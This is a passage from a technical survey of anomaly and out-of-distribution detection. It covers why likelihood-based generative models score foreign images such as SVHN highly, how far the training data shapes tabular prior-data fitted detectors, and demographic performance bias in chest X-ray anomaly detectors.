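| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per picture. The SVHN likelihoods are higher as a group, so a few outliers don't explain it. A PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic version of the autoencoder, showed the same reversal. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, so the reversal occurs in only one direction. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

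Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several easy explanations. The reversal was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it, and averaging five separately trained Glows left it almost unchanged. SVHN also still received higher likelihoods when they trained a version of Glow in which the volume term in the change-of-variables formula is the same for every input. That term had seemed a likely cause because it had been much higher for SVHN.

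Their own explanation concerns variance. They approximated the log-likelihood around the average picture by a quadratic curve. If the training data p* and the foreign data q have the same mean, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

where H contains the second derivatives of log p at the mean and the Σ are the two covariance matrices. In the constant-volume Glow the log-likelihood curves downwards whatever the weights, so the data with the smaller variance get the higher likelihood. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in the first, for example). In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The analysis predicts that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood of any picture, and it did so for both collections. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation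 crude, and their calculation covers only the constant-volume model.

The same effect appears without any neural network. Suppose inputs have independent features that follow bell curves with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for normal inputs and 0.5 for foreign ones. The density of normal inputs peaks at 0, and foreign values tend to be closer to 0, so foreign inputs usually get a higher density than normal ones. With one feature, a detector that uses the exact density has an AUROC of 0.30. With ten features the AUROC falls to 0.02, and with 3,072 it is practically zero.

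### Simple images and the complexity correction

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, argue that simple images of any kind, including those with low variance, get higher likelihoods. They scored a dozen image collections with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Single-colour images got the highest likelihoods, followed by three collections with large empty backgrounds, and random noise got the lowest.

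They then started with images of random noise, averaged the pixels over blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, and enlarged the results to the original size. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. These images don't depict anything, so the rise can't come from their content.

To measure complexity, Serrà and colleagues used the size of each picture after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9. A PNG compressor has never trained on CIFAR-10, yet its file sizes would detect foreign pictures about as well, or as badly, as the model's likelihoods. They therefore propose subtracting the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood:

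S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension. Suppose a photograph costs the model 3.5 bits and the compressor 4.5, while a house number costs them 2.4 and 2.6. The likelihood alone makes the house number look more normal, but the corrected scores are −1.0 and −0.2, so the house number is now the more anomalous of the two. The correction amounts to a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that spends L bits on an input in effect gives it a probability of 2^(−L). The compressor therefore supplies the assumption about anomalies that the Neyman–Pearson argument requires.

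Some of the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10 follow. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN.

| Foreign pictures | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
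| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the reversal for plain pictures but does much less for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain photographs of other objects. The last row is a control that should be 0.5, because its pictures are not foreign. With Glow, the corrected score partly separates training pictures from new ones, so some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may be unrelated to foreign content. The method also requires a suitable compressor, and Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that some kinds of data don't have one.

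### Typical inputs are not the most probable ones

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it gives house numbers the higher likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take this as a sign that the house numbers resemble the origin in the example with 100 features, where the density is highest but hardly any data fall. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and accepts it if

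| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ | ≤ ε

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. They set ε by drawing many batches from normal pictures that they had kept out of training.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two pictures and all batches of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 pictures per batch. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 nearly the same spread of likelihoods as new faces, so no threshold on the average likelihood could separate the two datasets. Results also depended on the model. With FashionMNIST as the normal data and NotMNIST (letters in various typefaces) as the foreign data, the test flagged 99% of two-picture batches when the model was a variational autoencoder, but only 1% of 25-picture batches when it was a PixelCNN.

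Needing batches is a serious restriction in practice, since a bank's fraudulent payments arrive mixed with legitimate ones. Zhang and colleagues also reject typicality as the explanation and blame errors in the estimated density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a simple picture can have high likelihood and still never appear among a model's samples because simple pictures vary in few independent ways, and so occupy a very thin region of pixel space. The density there can be enormous while the total probability, density times volume, stays tiny. The paper's detector therefore uses two thresholds, one for likelihood and one for an estimate of the number of independent directions of variation around the input.

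### Entropy differences between datasets

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. If inputs come from a distribution Q and the model's distribution is P_θ, then

average negative log-likelihood = KL(Q ‖ P_θ) + H(Q)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model describes Q. The second, the entropy of Q, measures how spread out Q is by itself. A detector measures only their sum. In the one-feature example above, the foreign inputs have a divergence of 0.32 nats and an entropy of 0.73, for a total of 1.04. The normal inputs have a divergence of zero, because the model describes them perfectly, but their entropy is 1.42. The foreign inputs fit the model worse but still have the lower total, because their entropy is so much lower.

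This also shows how the typicality test can miss foreign data. If the foreign values keep their standard deviation of 0.5 but their mean moves from 0 to 0.87, their average negative log-likelihood also becomes 1.42, so large batches pass. In a likelihood ratio, the entropy of the incoming data cancels on average, which may be why the complexity correction works. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they concede that errors in the model may also contribute.

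Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy explanation. They added random noise to SVHN images of house numbers and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or on faces. With little noise the AUROC was very low, but it rose rapidly to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. Noise doesn't make a house number more foreign, so the score must depend on something other than meaning.

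Their detector uses this. It compares each input with a memory bank of features from normal pictures, adds more noise to less similar inputs, and then computes the flow's likelihood. It worked about equally well when the flow received only the noise, so that all the information about content came from the memory bank. The experiment is weaker evidence for entropy in particular, because noise also makes a picture harder to compress and reduces the resemblance between neighbouring pixels. The noise may well also increase the divergence, which Kim and Yoon leave out of their lower bound because they can't control it.

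If entropy differences add up over many features, the reversal should be rarer in data with few features. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a simple flow on 47 tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, and its average of 0.858 was the highest of the 14 methods compared, although the researchers had chosen every method's settings using the same labelled tables. They also reduced images to fewer components. With CIFAR-100 as normal and SVHN as foreign, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, which is still a reversal. They think reversals are rarer in tables partly because the features are less correlated.

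### The latent prior and the architecture

Researchers call a flow's simple distribution, p_z, the latent prior. It is usually a single bell curve in many dimensions, whereas real data often form separate clusters, like trousers and sneakers in FashionMNIST. A smooth, reversible map can't split one connected region into two, so it leaves a bridge of high density between the clusters, as RealNVP did between the two crescents. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, generated two clusters of points and scored foreign points that lay between them. With a single bell curve, the foreign points had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of the normal points. With one bell curve for each cluster, the foreign points' average fell to −40.11.

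The change also helped when Glow was trained on pictures of trousers and sneakers, raising its negative log-likelihood for MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680. With a single bell curve, the figure was only 1,792 after training on trousers alone and 1,595 after training on sneakers alone, so simpler training data can't account for the whole improvement. For CIFAR-10, Kamoi and Kobayashi had to reduce the training data to one cluster of similar pictures from each of two classes, and even then the effect on Glow was limited.

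Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flow to see how it earns a high likelihood. RealNVP and Glow consist of coupling layers, each of which leaves one part of the picture, x_id, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

y = (x_change + t(x_id)) × exp(s(x_id))

Small neural networks compute the shift t and the scale s from the pixels that the layer leaves unchanged. The volume term of the likelihood is the sum of the values of s, so training favours large scales. A large scale pushes the output y far from zero, where the latent prior is low, unless the shift has already cancelled most of x_change, the pixels that the layer changes. The likelihood is therefore high whenever the network can predict the changed pixels from the unchanged ones. In many layers, the changed and unchanged pixels alternate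 like the squares of a checkerboard. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the prediction is easy for almost any picture and easiest for one with large plain areas. A flow trained only on clothing accurately predicted the changed pixels in images of handwritten digits.

This points to the architecture's inductive bias. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture while keeping the training data and objective the same. They added a narrow bottleneck to the small networks, which prevents them from copying neighbouring pixels. The reversal disappeared when the model was trained on FashionMNIST. When it was trained on faces, the ranking improved, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood.

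### Data, architecture or objective?

A test on foreign data compares inputs under one finished model. It can show that the scores follow plainness or smoothness rather than what a picture depicts, but it can't show whether the training data, the architecture or the objective is responsible, because it changes none of them. The reversal disappears when the model is trained on SVHN, which could be an effect of the training data. The same result would also come from a model that assigns higher likelihood to plain pictures whatever its training, because the foreign pictures are then more complex than the training pictures.

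The bottleneck experiment shows that the architecture matters, but other changes to the same kind of flow also help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that RealNVP can tell two datasets apart when trained to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other, so the architecture doesn't rule out the distinction. The flow also gave SVHN a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.73, when it received features from an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels. These features had 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the pixels, which makes it unlikely that the number of dimensions alone causes the failure.

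Kirichenko and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the training set doesn't determine what counts as foreign. They take any model with a bounded density and draw balls around the training examples, small enough to contain at most half of the probability in total. They keep the density inside the balls and move the rest of the probability close to some foreign pictures. The new model has the same training likelihood as the old one but gives the foreign pictures a density as high as you like. It would also give new normal pictures no density, which real flows don't do, so the proof shows that the training objective allows such a model, but not that training would produce one.

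The scoring rule may also be at fault. Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that the outlines of a foreign picture often remain visible in the latent space after a flow maps it there. Bomatter and colleagues turned a related idea into a test for modern continuous flows. If an input is normal, the thousands of numbers in its latent vector should look like independent draws from a bell curve, so the test checks the shape of their distribution and whether they correlate with one another. In comparisons across datasets, it consistently did better than the likelihood of the same flow, which shows that the flow contained information the likelihood did not capture. Li and colleagues found that a Diffusion Transformer, a newer kind of generator, can also fail badly at detecting foreign data.

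A good result on foreign data deserves as much suspicion as a bad one. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller pictures, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs pictures, and the detector was apparently detecting the blur.

### Writing the expectation into a time-series model

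If likelihood training leaves the idea of the unexpected open, a developer can try to state it explicitly. Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, do this for measurements over time. Their flow maps each measurement, given a stretch of earlier ones, to a latent point z_t. This point should scatter around a mean that moves according to a simple rule:

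μ_t = A μ_(t−1) + b

Training fits the flow together with A and b. The trained detector then subtracts the expected mean from each latent point and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the differences in a window of consecutive points follow a standard normal distribution. If they don't, it flags the window, even if each measurement has a high likelihood.

On an artificial series with one change of frequency and two of amplitude, the likelihood score caught only the change of frequency, while the new test caught all three. With a window of 64 points, the test's overall advantage was small, with an AUROC of 0.731 against 0.709, and with a window of 200 its AUROC fell to 0.648. On the real single-variable series of the TSB-AD benchmark, the same model's likelihood did better than the test, scoring 0.41 against 0.34 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. Baumgartner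 and colleagues suspect that the benchmark contains many isolated spikes, which a test over a whole window dilutes.

The same test is more useful to an auditor as a check, after training, on whether the normal data follow the prescribed dynamics. NIST similarly advises checking for a bell curve before using Grubbs's test. On one set of heart recordings, none of the single-variable series passed, and neither score did well. Passing does not guarantee good detection. All the series in a collection of stock data passed, but the test scored 0.82 there, while an isolation forest, which assumes no dynamics, scored 0.99.

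### When a benchmark inverts the scores

Researchers also make foreign data by splitting one dataset. They hold out one class, such as the cats in CIFAR-10, treat the other nine as normal, and repeat this for every class. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) show in *Testing the Test* that on some datasets the held-out class often gets lower anomaly scores than the normal classes. They applied three standard scores to both raw pixels and the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder: distance to the nearest neighbours, isolation forest, and local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

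To predict the problem, they measure how thoroughly the classes mix. For each picture i, they find its k nearest neighbours and compute the share that carry a different label:

ℓ_k(i) = (1/k) Σ 1[y_j ≠ y_i], summed over the neighbours j of i

The leakage index is the average over all pictures. It is 0 if every neighbourhood contains a single class, and about 0.9 if ten equally large classes are completely mixed. The inversion rate below is the share of pairs of held-out class and score that have an AUROC under 0.5.

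| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Inversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder codes | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder codes | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Imagenette | Autoencoder codes | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Reversing the score doesn't solve this. On CIFAR-10, detection is well above chance for some held-out classes and well below it for others, so a reversed score would help with some classes and hurt with the rest, and nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will occur. The inversions on raw pixels also occur without any trained network, so a classical detector can produce them too if its representation mixes the classes.

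The index separates Fashion-MNIST from the two harder datasets, but the table has only six rows, and the index misses some of the variation. The autoencoder codes for Fashion-MNIST have the lowest leakage in the table, yet their inversion rate is several times that of the pixels. Computing the index also requires labels for the anomalies, so a researcher can use it to vet a benchmark before running a detector, but a bank couldn't compute it for incoming payments.

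## Experiments that change what a detector is trained on

A developer who can retrain a detector can directly measure how its training data affect its scores. They train two versions on different data, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores the versions give to the same inputs. Researchers have done this with tabular data, pictures of clothing and chest X-rays. The results are easiest to interpret when the detectors learn only from artificial data, because anyone can read the program that generates those data.

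### Prior-data fitted networks

A prior-data fitted network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on whole artificial tables. Its designer writes a program that can produce many kinds of table. At each training step, the program picks a random recipe φ and uses it to generate normal rows and outliers. The network receives some of the normal rows as a reference set, along with other rows without labels, and estimates the probability that each unlabeled row is an outlier. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average surprisal of the correct labels. The weights then stay fixed. For a real table, the user supplies a reference set and a new row, and the network returns its estimate in one pass.

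With enough training, this answer approximates what Bayesian statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

Here y is the label of the new row x, and D is the reference set. The formula averages the recipes' predictions for y, weighting each recipe φ in proportion to how well it explains the reference set, p(D | φ), and how often the designer's program picks it, p(φ).

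Suppose there are only two recipes, and the program picks each one half the time. The reference set is three times as probable under the first as under the second, so the recipes get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the new row is an outlier with probability 0.9 under the first recipe and 0.1 under the second, its overall outlier probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the designer had instead made the second recipe nine times as common as the first, the weights would be 0.25 and 0.75, and the outlier probability would be 0.30. The reference set and the new row are the same in both cases, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the row only in the first.

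In these networks, the Bayesian prior p(φ) becomes the main part of the training prior, though the network's design still affects how good the approximation is.

Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024) built FoMo-0D, the first such network for outlier detection in tables. Their program draws normal rows with up to 100 features from a Gaussian mixture of up to five bell-shaped clusters. For the outliers, it keeps the same clusters but multiplies the variance of some randomly chosen features by five, and it uses only points that fall outside the region containing 90% of the original mixture. Training on 1.6 million of these tables took about 25 hours on one graphics processor.

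Real tables seldom look like this, yet FoMo-0D did well on the 57 real datasets of ADBench, a standard benchmark. Only one of 26 other detectors did significantly better, and that one also relies on nearest neighbours. Shen and colleagues also checked how well Gaussian mixtures fit each dataset. FoMo-0D ranked in the top half of the detectors on many datasets where the fit was bad, so a detector can be useful on data well outside its prior. Part of the reason may be a preprocessing step that reshapes each real feature to look more like a bell curve before the network receives it.

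On artificial tables outside the prior, the AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.948 when the cluster centres and variances were far outside the training range, and to 0.854 when several such changes were combined. But it rose to 1.000 when the outliers had a value of exactly 0 or 1 in one feature, which the network had never trained on. These changes also make the task harder or easier, so they don't isolate the effect of training. Isolating that effect requires changing the training tables while keeping the test tables the same.

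### Training on one kind of outlier

In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the original FoMo-0D network separately on five kinds of artificial outlier, including the Gaussian-mixture kind. They did this while developing OutFormer, the successor to FoMo-0D.

Two more kinds of outlier come from structural causal models, in which some variables are computed from others. In a table of parcels, the postage might depend on the weight. A *measurement* outlier occurs when one variable gets an unusually large error, such as a misread weight, and the error carries over to every variable that depends on it. A *structural* outlier occurs when the dependence breaks or reverses, as when a parcel's postage no longer depends on its weight.

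The last two kinds are made with copulas, which describe how features vary together, independent of how each feature is distributed. The program makes a *probabilistic* outlier by pushing some features to the extreme ends of their distributions. For a *dependence* outlier, it keeps each value ordinary but breaks the usual relationship between features. For example, it could take a person at the 90th percentile for both height and arm span and move the arm span to the 10th percentile.

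The table gives each network's average AUROC on each kind of outlier, along with results for two classical detectors that don't train on outliers.

| Trained on | Dependence | Probabilistic | Structural | Measurement | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 0.994 | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.748 |
| Probabilistic | 0.861 | 0.923 | 0.646 | 0.701 | 0.831 |
| Structural | 0.785 | 0.803 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.760 |
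| Measurement | 0.767 | 0.835 | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.753 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.862 | 0.902 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.941 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.849 | 0.890 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.864 |
| Isolation forest | 0.677 | 0.776 | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.742 |

The network trained on dependence outliers detects them almost perfectly, but its AUROC drops to 0.748 on Gaussian-mixture outliers, where another network with the same design reaches 0.941. Both networks were tested on the same kind of tables, so the difference comes from the training tables.

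Changing the training tables usually changes both the normal rows and the outliers, but the two copula networks were trained on normal rows from the same generator. On dependence outliers, one scores 0.994 and the other 0.861, so the choice of training outliers makes a large difference by itself. It makes almost no difference for the two causal kinds, measurement and structural outliers. A network trained on measurement outliers does as well on structural ones as a network trained on those.

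The table also contains evidence that the training prior can matter little. The network trained on Gaussian mixtures comes within about 0.02 of the best score on three of the four other kinds of outlier. Its scores also differ from those of plain nearest-neighbour distance by at most 0.013, except on the kind of outlier it was trained on. This suggests that training on Gaussian mixtures teaches the network something similar to a nearest-neighbour rule. Shen and colleagues found a hint of the same thing inside FoMo-0D, where an outlier draws more heavily on nearby reference rows than on random ones. An auditor who compared only the Gaussian-mixture network with the nearest-neighbour rule on structural outliers would find no effect of training.

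### Mixing priors and choosing the order

The obvious remedy for a narrow prior is to train on all five kinds. At first, this made Ding and colleagues' network worse on real data:

| Training | Gaussian-mixture tables | All artificial tables | ADBench (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures only | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.920 |
| All kinds, random order | 0.873 | 0.937 | 0.898 |
| All kinds, with curriculum | 0.930 | 0.968 | 0.926 |

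They trace the drop to the gradients, which determine how far each example moves the weights. The other kinds of table produced larger gradients than the Gaussian mixtures, so they dominated training and the network learned the Gaussian mixtures less well. This hurt its performance on ADBench, where many outliers resemble Gaussian noise.

Their solution is a curriculum that decides during training which tables to generate next. It divides the tables into categories by kind and number of features, and gives each category a reward equal to the variance of its losses:

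r = (1/n) Σ (lᵢ − l̄)²

where lᵢ is the loss on one row and l̄ is the category's average. If every row has a loss of 0.7, which is about what guessing produces, the reward is 0. If half of the rows have a loss of 0.1 and the other half 2.1, the reward is 1. The program then generates more tables from categories with high rewards, which contain both rows that the network already gets right and rows that it gets badly wrong. It also ignores rows whose loss is above a limit that changes over time.

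The final gain over Gaussian mixtures alone is only 0.006 on ADBench, which could easily be due to chance differences between training runs. The order has a much larger effect. Ding and colleagues also tried a curriculum that favoured the categories with the largest gradients. On a rescaled AUROC, it reached 0.737 on ADBench, compared with 0.943 for random order and 0.967 for their own curriculum. All three networks had access to the same generators. An auditor with a complete list of a detector's training data would therefore still not know what the detector had learned from it.

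How much a particular prior matters also depends on which other priors it is mixed with. When Ding and colleagues removed one kind of outlier at a time, performance fell most without Gaussian mixtures. Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja (2026), in *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown*, got the opposite result with a similar network trained partly on Gaussian mixtures and partly on artificial classification tables, in which some classes count as normal and the rest as anomalous. On 38 real datasets, removing the Gaussian mixtures lowered the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.880, while removing the classification tables lowered it to 0.760.

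The second figure, for a network trained only on Gaussian mixtures, is far below the 0.920 that Ding and colleagues report for theirs. The two groups used different networks and only partly overlapping test datasets, and they generated their outliers differently. In TACTIC, for example, some outliers are whole clusters moved away from the normal ones. So a label such as "trained on Gaussian mixtures" isn't enough to predict how a detector will behave.

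Marszałek and colleagues also varied the reference sets used to train the network. One version always got clean reference sets, while the other got sets with hidden anomalies, numbering between 5% and 30% of the normal rows. On real data, the first version did best when the reference set was clean. As the share of hidden anomalies grew, its lead over the classical detectors nearly disappeared, while the second version stayed at or near the top. The second version had learned in training to allow for masking by hidden anomalies.

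### Detectors that never trained on outliers

A detector can perform well without any training on outliers. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, started from TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network trained on ordinary classification with artificial tables. They ran a real dataset's rows through it, took the activations from its last layers, and scored each new row by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the reference rows. They tested this method on 47 ADBench datasets, both with TabPFN's weights unchanged and after briefly training it further on each reference set.

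When the reference sets contained hidden anomalies, the two versions had average AUROCs of 0.797 and 0.800, compared with 0.764 for the isolation forest, the best of the other detectors. A plain nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.741 on TabPFN's activations and 0.739 on the raw table, so the activations alone contributed little. The biggest improvement came from giving less weight to reference rows that lie far from their own neighbours, since these may be hidden anomalies.

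With clean reference sets, nearest-neighbour distance on the raw table had the best average rank of all 18 methods, and its AUROC of 0.851 was only slightly below the best, 0.859. Across more than 1,500 real datasets, Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between this simple rule and OutFormer, although OutFormer did better on a measure of precision and recall.

Bershtman and Cohen write that training a detector on artificial outliers fixes its assumptions about anomalies. Their own method avoids this but relies on the nearest-neighbour assumption that anomalies lie in sparse regions. They also found a flaw in ADBench's official code, which copies rows of the twelve smallest datasets before splitting them, so most test rows in those datasets have an exact copy in the training set. Marszałek and colleagues followed the official procedure, so some of their scores may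 be too high.

### Known anomalies in the training set

Detectors can learn from real examples of anomalies as well as from artificial tables. A bank, for instance, usually has records of past frauds that it could add to the training data. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested how adding such records affects the detection of other anomalies.

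Ye and colleagues trained a deep one-class network on 6,000 pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST, which served as the normal images. They then trained a variant that can also learn from known anomalies, adding 600 pictures of either shirts or sneakers. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of normal pictures and measured the share of each other class that it caught. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

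| Test images | Tops only | Tops and known shirts | Tops and known sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Pullovers | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Coats | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Dresses | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Bags | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Trousers | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Sandals | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Sneakers | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Boots | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Adding shirts greatly improved the detection of shirts, pullovers and coats, but made the detector miss most of the boots it would have caught without any known anomalies. Adding sneakers improved the detection of all footwear and did almost no harm elsewhere. Ye and colleagues found that the harm occurs mainly when the known anomalies resemble normal images, as shirts resemble tops. They think this is because separating such images requires a larger change to the scoring function, which affects other anomalies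 unevenly.

Comparing the last two columns is more informative than comparing either with the first. Adding known anomalies also means changing the training objective, so the first column differs from the others in two ways. The last two differ only in which anomalies the training set contained, and the share of boots caught is 0.29 in one and 1.00 in the other.

The pattern also appeared in recordings of mobile radio traffic. A detector trained only on normal use caught 99% of two wideband attacks and almost none of two narrowband ones. After training on one of the narrowband attacks, it caught at least 93% of both narrowband kinds, but only 38% and 50% of the wideband ones. The size of the effect depends on the detector. In the clothing images, an autoencoder trained with shirts as known anomalies still caught 90% of boots, down from 98%. Mixing the known anomalies also reduced the effect.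 With equal numbers of shirts and sneakers, trousers were the only class that the one-class detector caught less often than before.

Ye and colleagues also calculated how many labelled examples an auditor needs to measure such a change. They compare two detectors by the difference in the share of anomalies they catch at the same false positive rate. Their guarantee for estimating this difference to within ε requires a number of examples that grows roughly as 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies among them. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples, and lowering α from 10% to 1% takes about a hundred times as many. The guarantee also assumes that these anomalies are representative of the ones the detector will meet, which nobody can check for a new kind of fraud.

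OutFormer's table reports a later test of the same question with a different kind of detector. It confirms that training on one kind of anomaly can leave a detector weak on another. It also fits the finding that the harm depends on which kinds are used for training and testing, because Gaussian-mixture training transferred well to most other kinds while dependence training did not.

### Patient groups in chest X-rays

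Most detectors train only on normal examples, so the developer's main choice is which ones to include. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, tested how this choice affects different groups of patients. They trained detectors on chest X-rays with no recorded disease and varied each group's share of the training set.

They used three public collections from American hospitals. MIMIC-CXR has 371,110 images from Boston, ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 from Bethesda, and CheXpert has 224,316 from Stanford. They compared men with women, and patients aged 31 or younger with patients aged 61 or older. In MIMIC-CXR, they also compared patients who identified as white with those who identified as Black. From each collection, they first set aside test images with equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients from the two groups being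 compared. They then built training sets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

Meissen and colleagues tested the two methods that had performed best in an earlier comparison of medical detectors. The main one was a feature autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds features from another image network instead of pixels. The second was Reverse Distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's features on normal images and fails to do so on unusual ones. The team repeated every experiment with ten random seeds and trained 1,560 models in total.

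They also needed a suitable measure. An ordinary AUROC for women compares diseased women with healthy women, so it doesn't change if the detector gives all women higher scores. But a hospital normally uses one threshold for everybody, and higher scores then mean more false alarms for healthy women. (Separate thresholds could reduce the problem, but the hospital would have to know each patient's group.) The subgroup AUROC, or sAUROC, therefore combines the share of diseased patients caught in the whole population with the false positive rate in one group:

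sAUROC(s) = ∫ TPR_all d(FPR_s)

The sAUROC for group s is the chance that a random diseased patient from any group scores higher than a random healthy patient from group s. Suppose healthy patients in group A score 1 and 2, and diseased patients score 3 and 5. In group B, healthy patients score 4 and 6, and diseased patients score 7 and 8. The ordinary AUROC is 1 in both groups. The sAUROC is 1 for A but 0.625 for B, because in three of the eight pairs a diseased patient scores lower than a healthy patient from B. A threshold low enough to flag every diseased patient would also flag both healthy patients in B.

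However, the measure pools diseased patients across groups, so it doesn't show which group's diseased patients the detector misses. With a threshold of 6, the detector would miss both diseased patients in group A, even though that group has a perfect sAUROC.

In the experiments by Meissen and colleagues, a group's sAUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training set. The average correlation was 0.979 for sex and 0.971 for age. For race it was 0.682 with a wide spread, mainly because the share of white patients had little effect on their results. Meissen and colleagues could predict the sAUROC for any mixture by training a detector only at 0% and 100% and interpolating linearly between the two results, with an average error of about 0.006 or less. Reverse Distillation showed the same linear pattern.

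Based on the slopes, going from a training set with no women to one with only women raised the sAUROC for women by about 0.089. The corresponding increases were 0.050 for men, 0.074 for young patients and 0.040 for old patients. As a group's share of the training set fell, its anomaly scores rose, and so did its false positive rate at a threshold that caught 95% of disease. The ordinary AUROC within each group didn't follow this pattern. Groups that were rarer in the training set therefore got higher scores overall, whether or not the patients were ill.

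Even with balanced training data, sAUROC was significantly higher for men than for women in all three collections. In ChestX-ray14 it was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, a gap larger than the average effect of changing the share of women from 0% to 100%. Scores were higher for old patients than for young ones in two collections, but in MIMIC-CXR they were higher for the young (0.73 against 0.63). Race was the only attribute without a significant gap. The gap between men and women was smallest when the training set was 70% female in CheXpert, 80% female in MIMIC-CXR and 100% female in ChestX-ray14.

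Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups may be harder for a detector to learn than others. Disease may also be harder to recognise in some groups, or their labels may contain more errors. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and such labels are less reliable for the oldest patients.

A further analysis used MIMIC-CXR's natural mix of patients for training. The gap between men and women was 0.085 among old patients and 0.042 among young ones, so old women were at a particular disadvantage. This analysis didn't vary that mix, so unlike the main experiments it can't show that the training data caused the difference.

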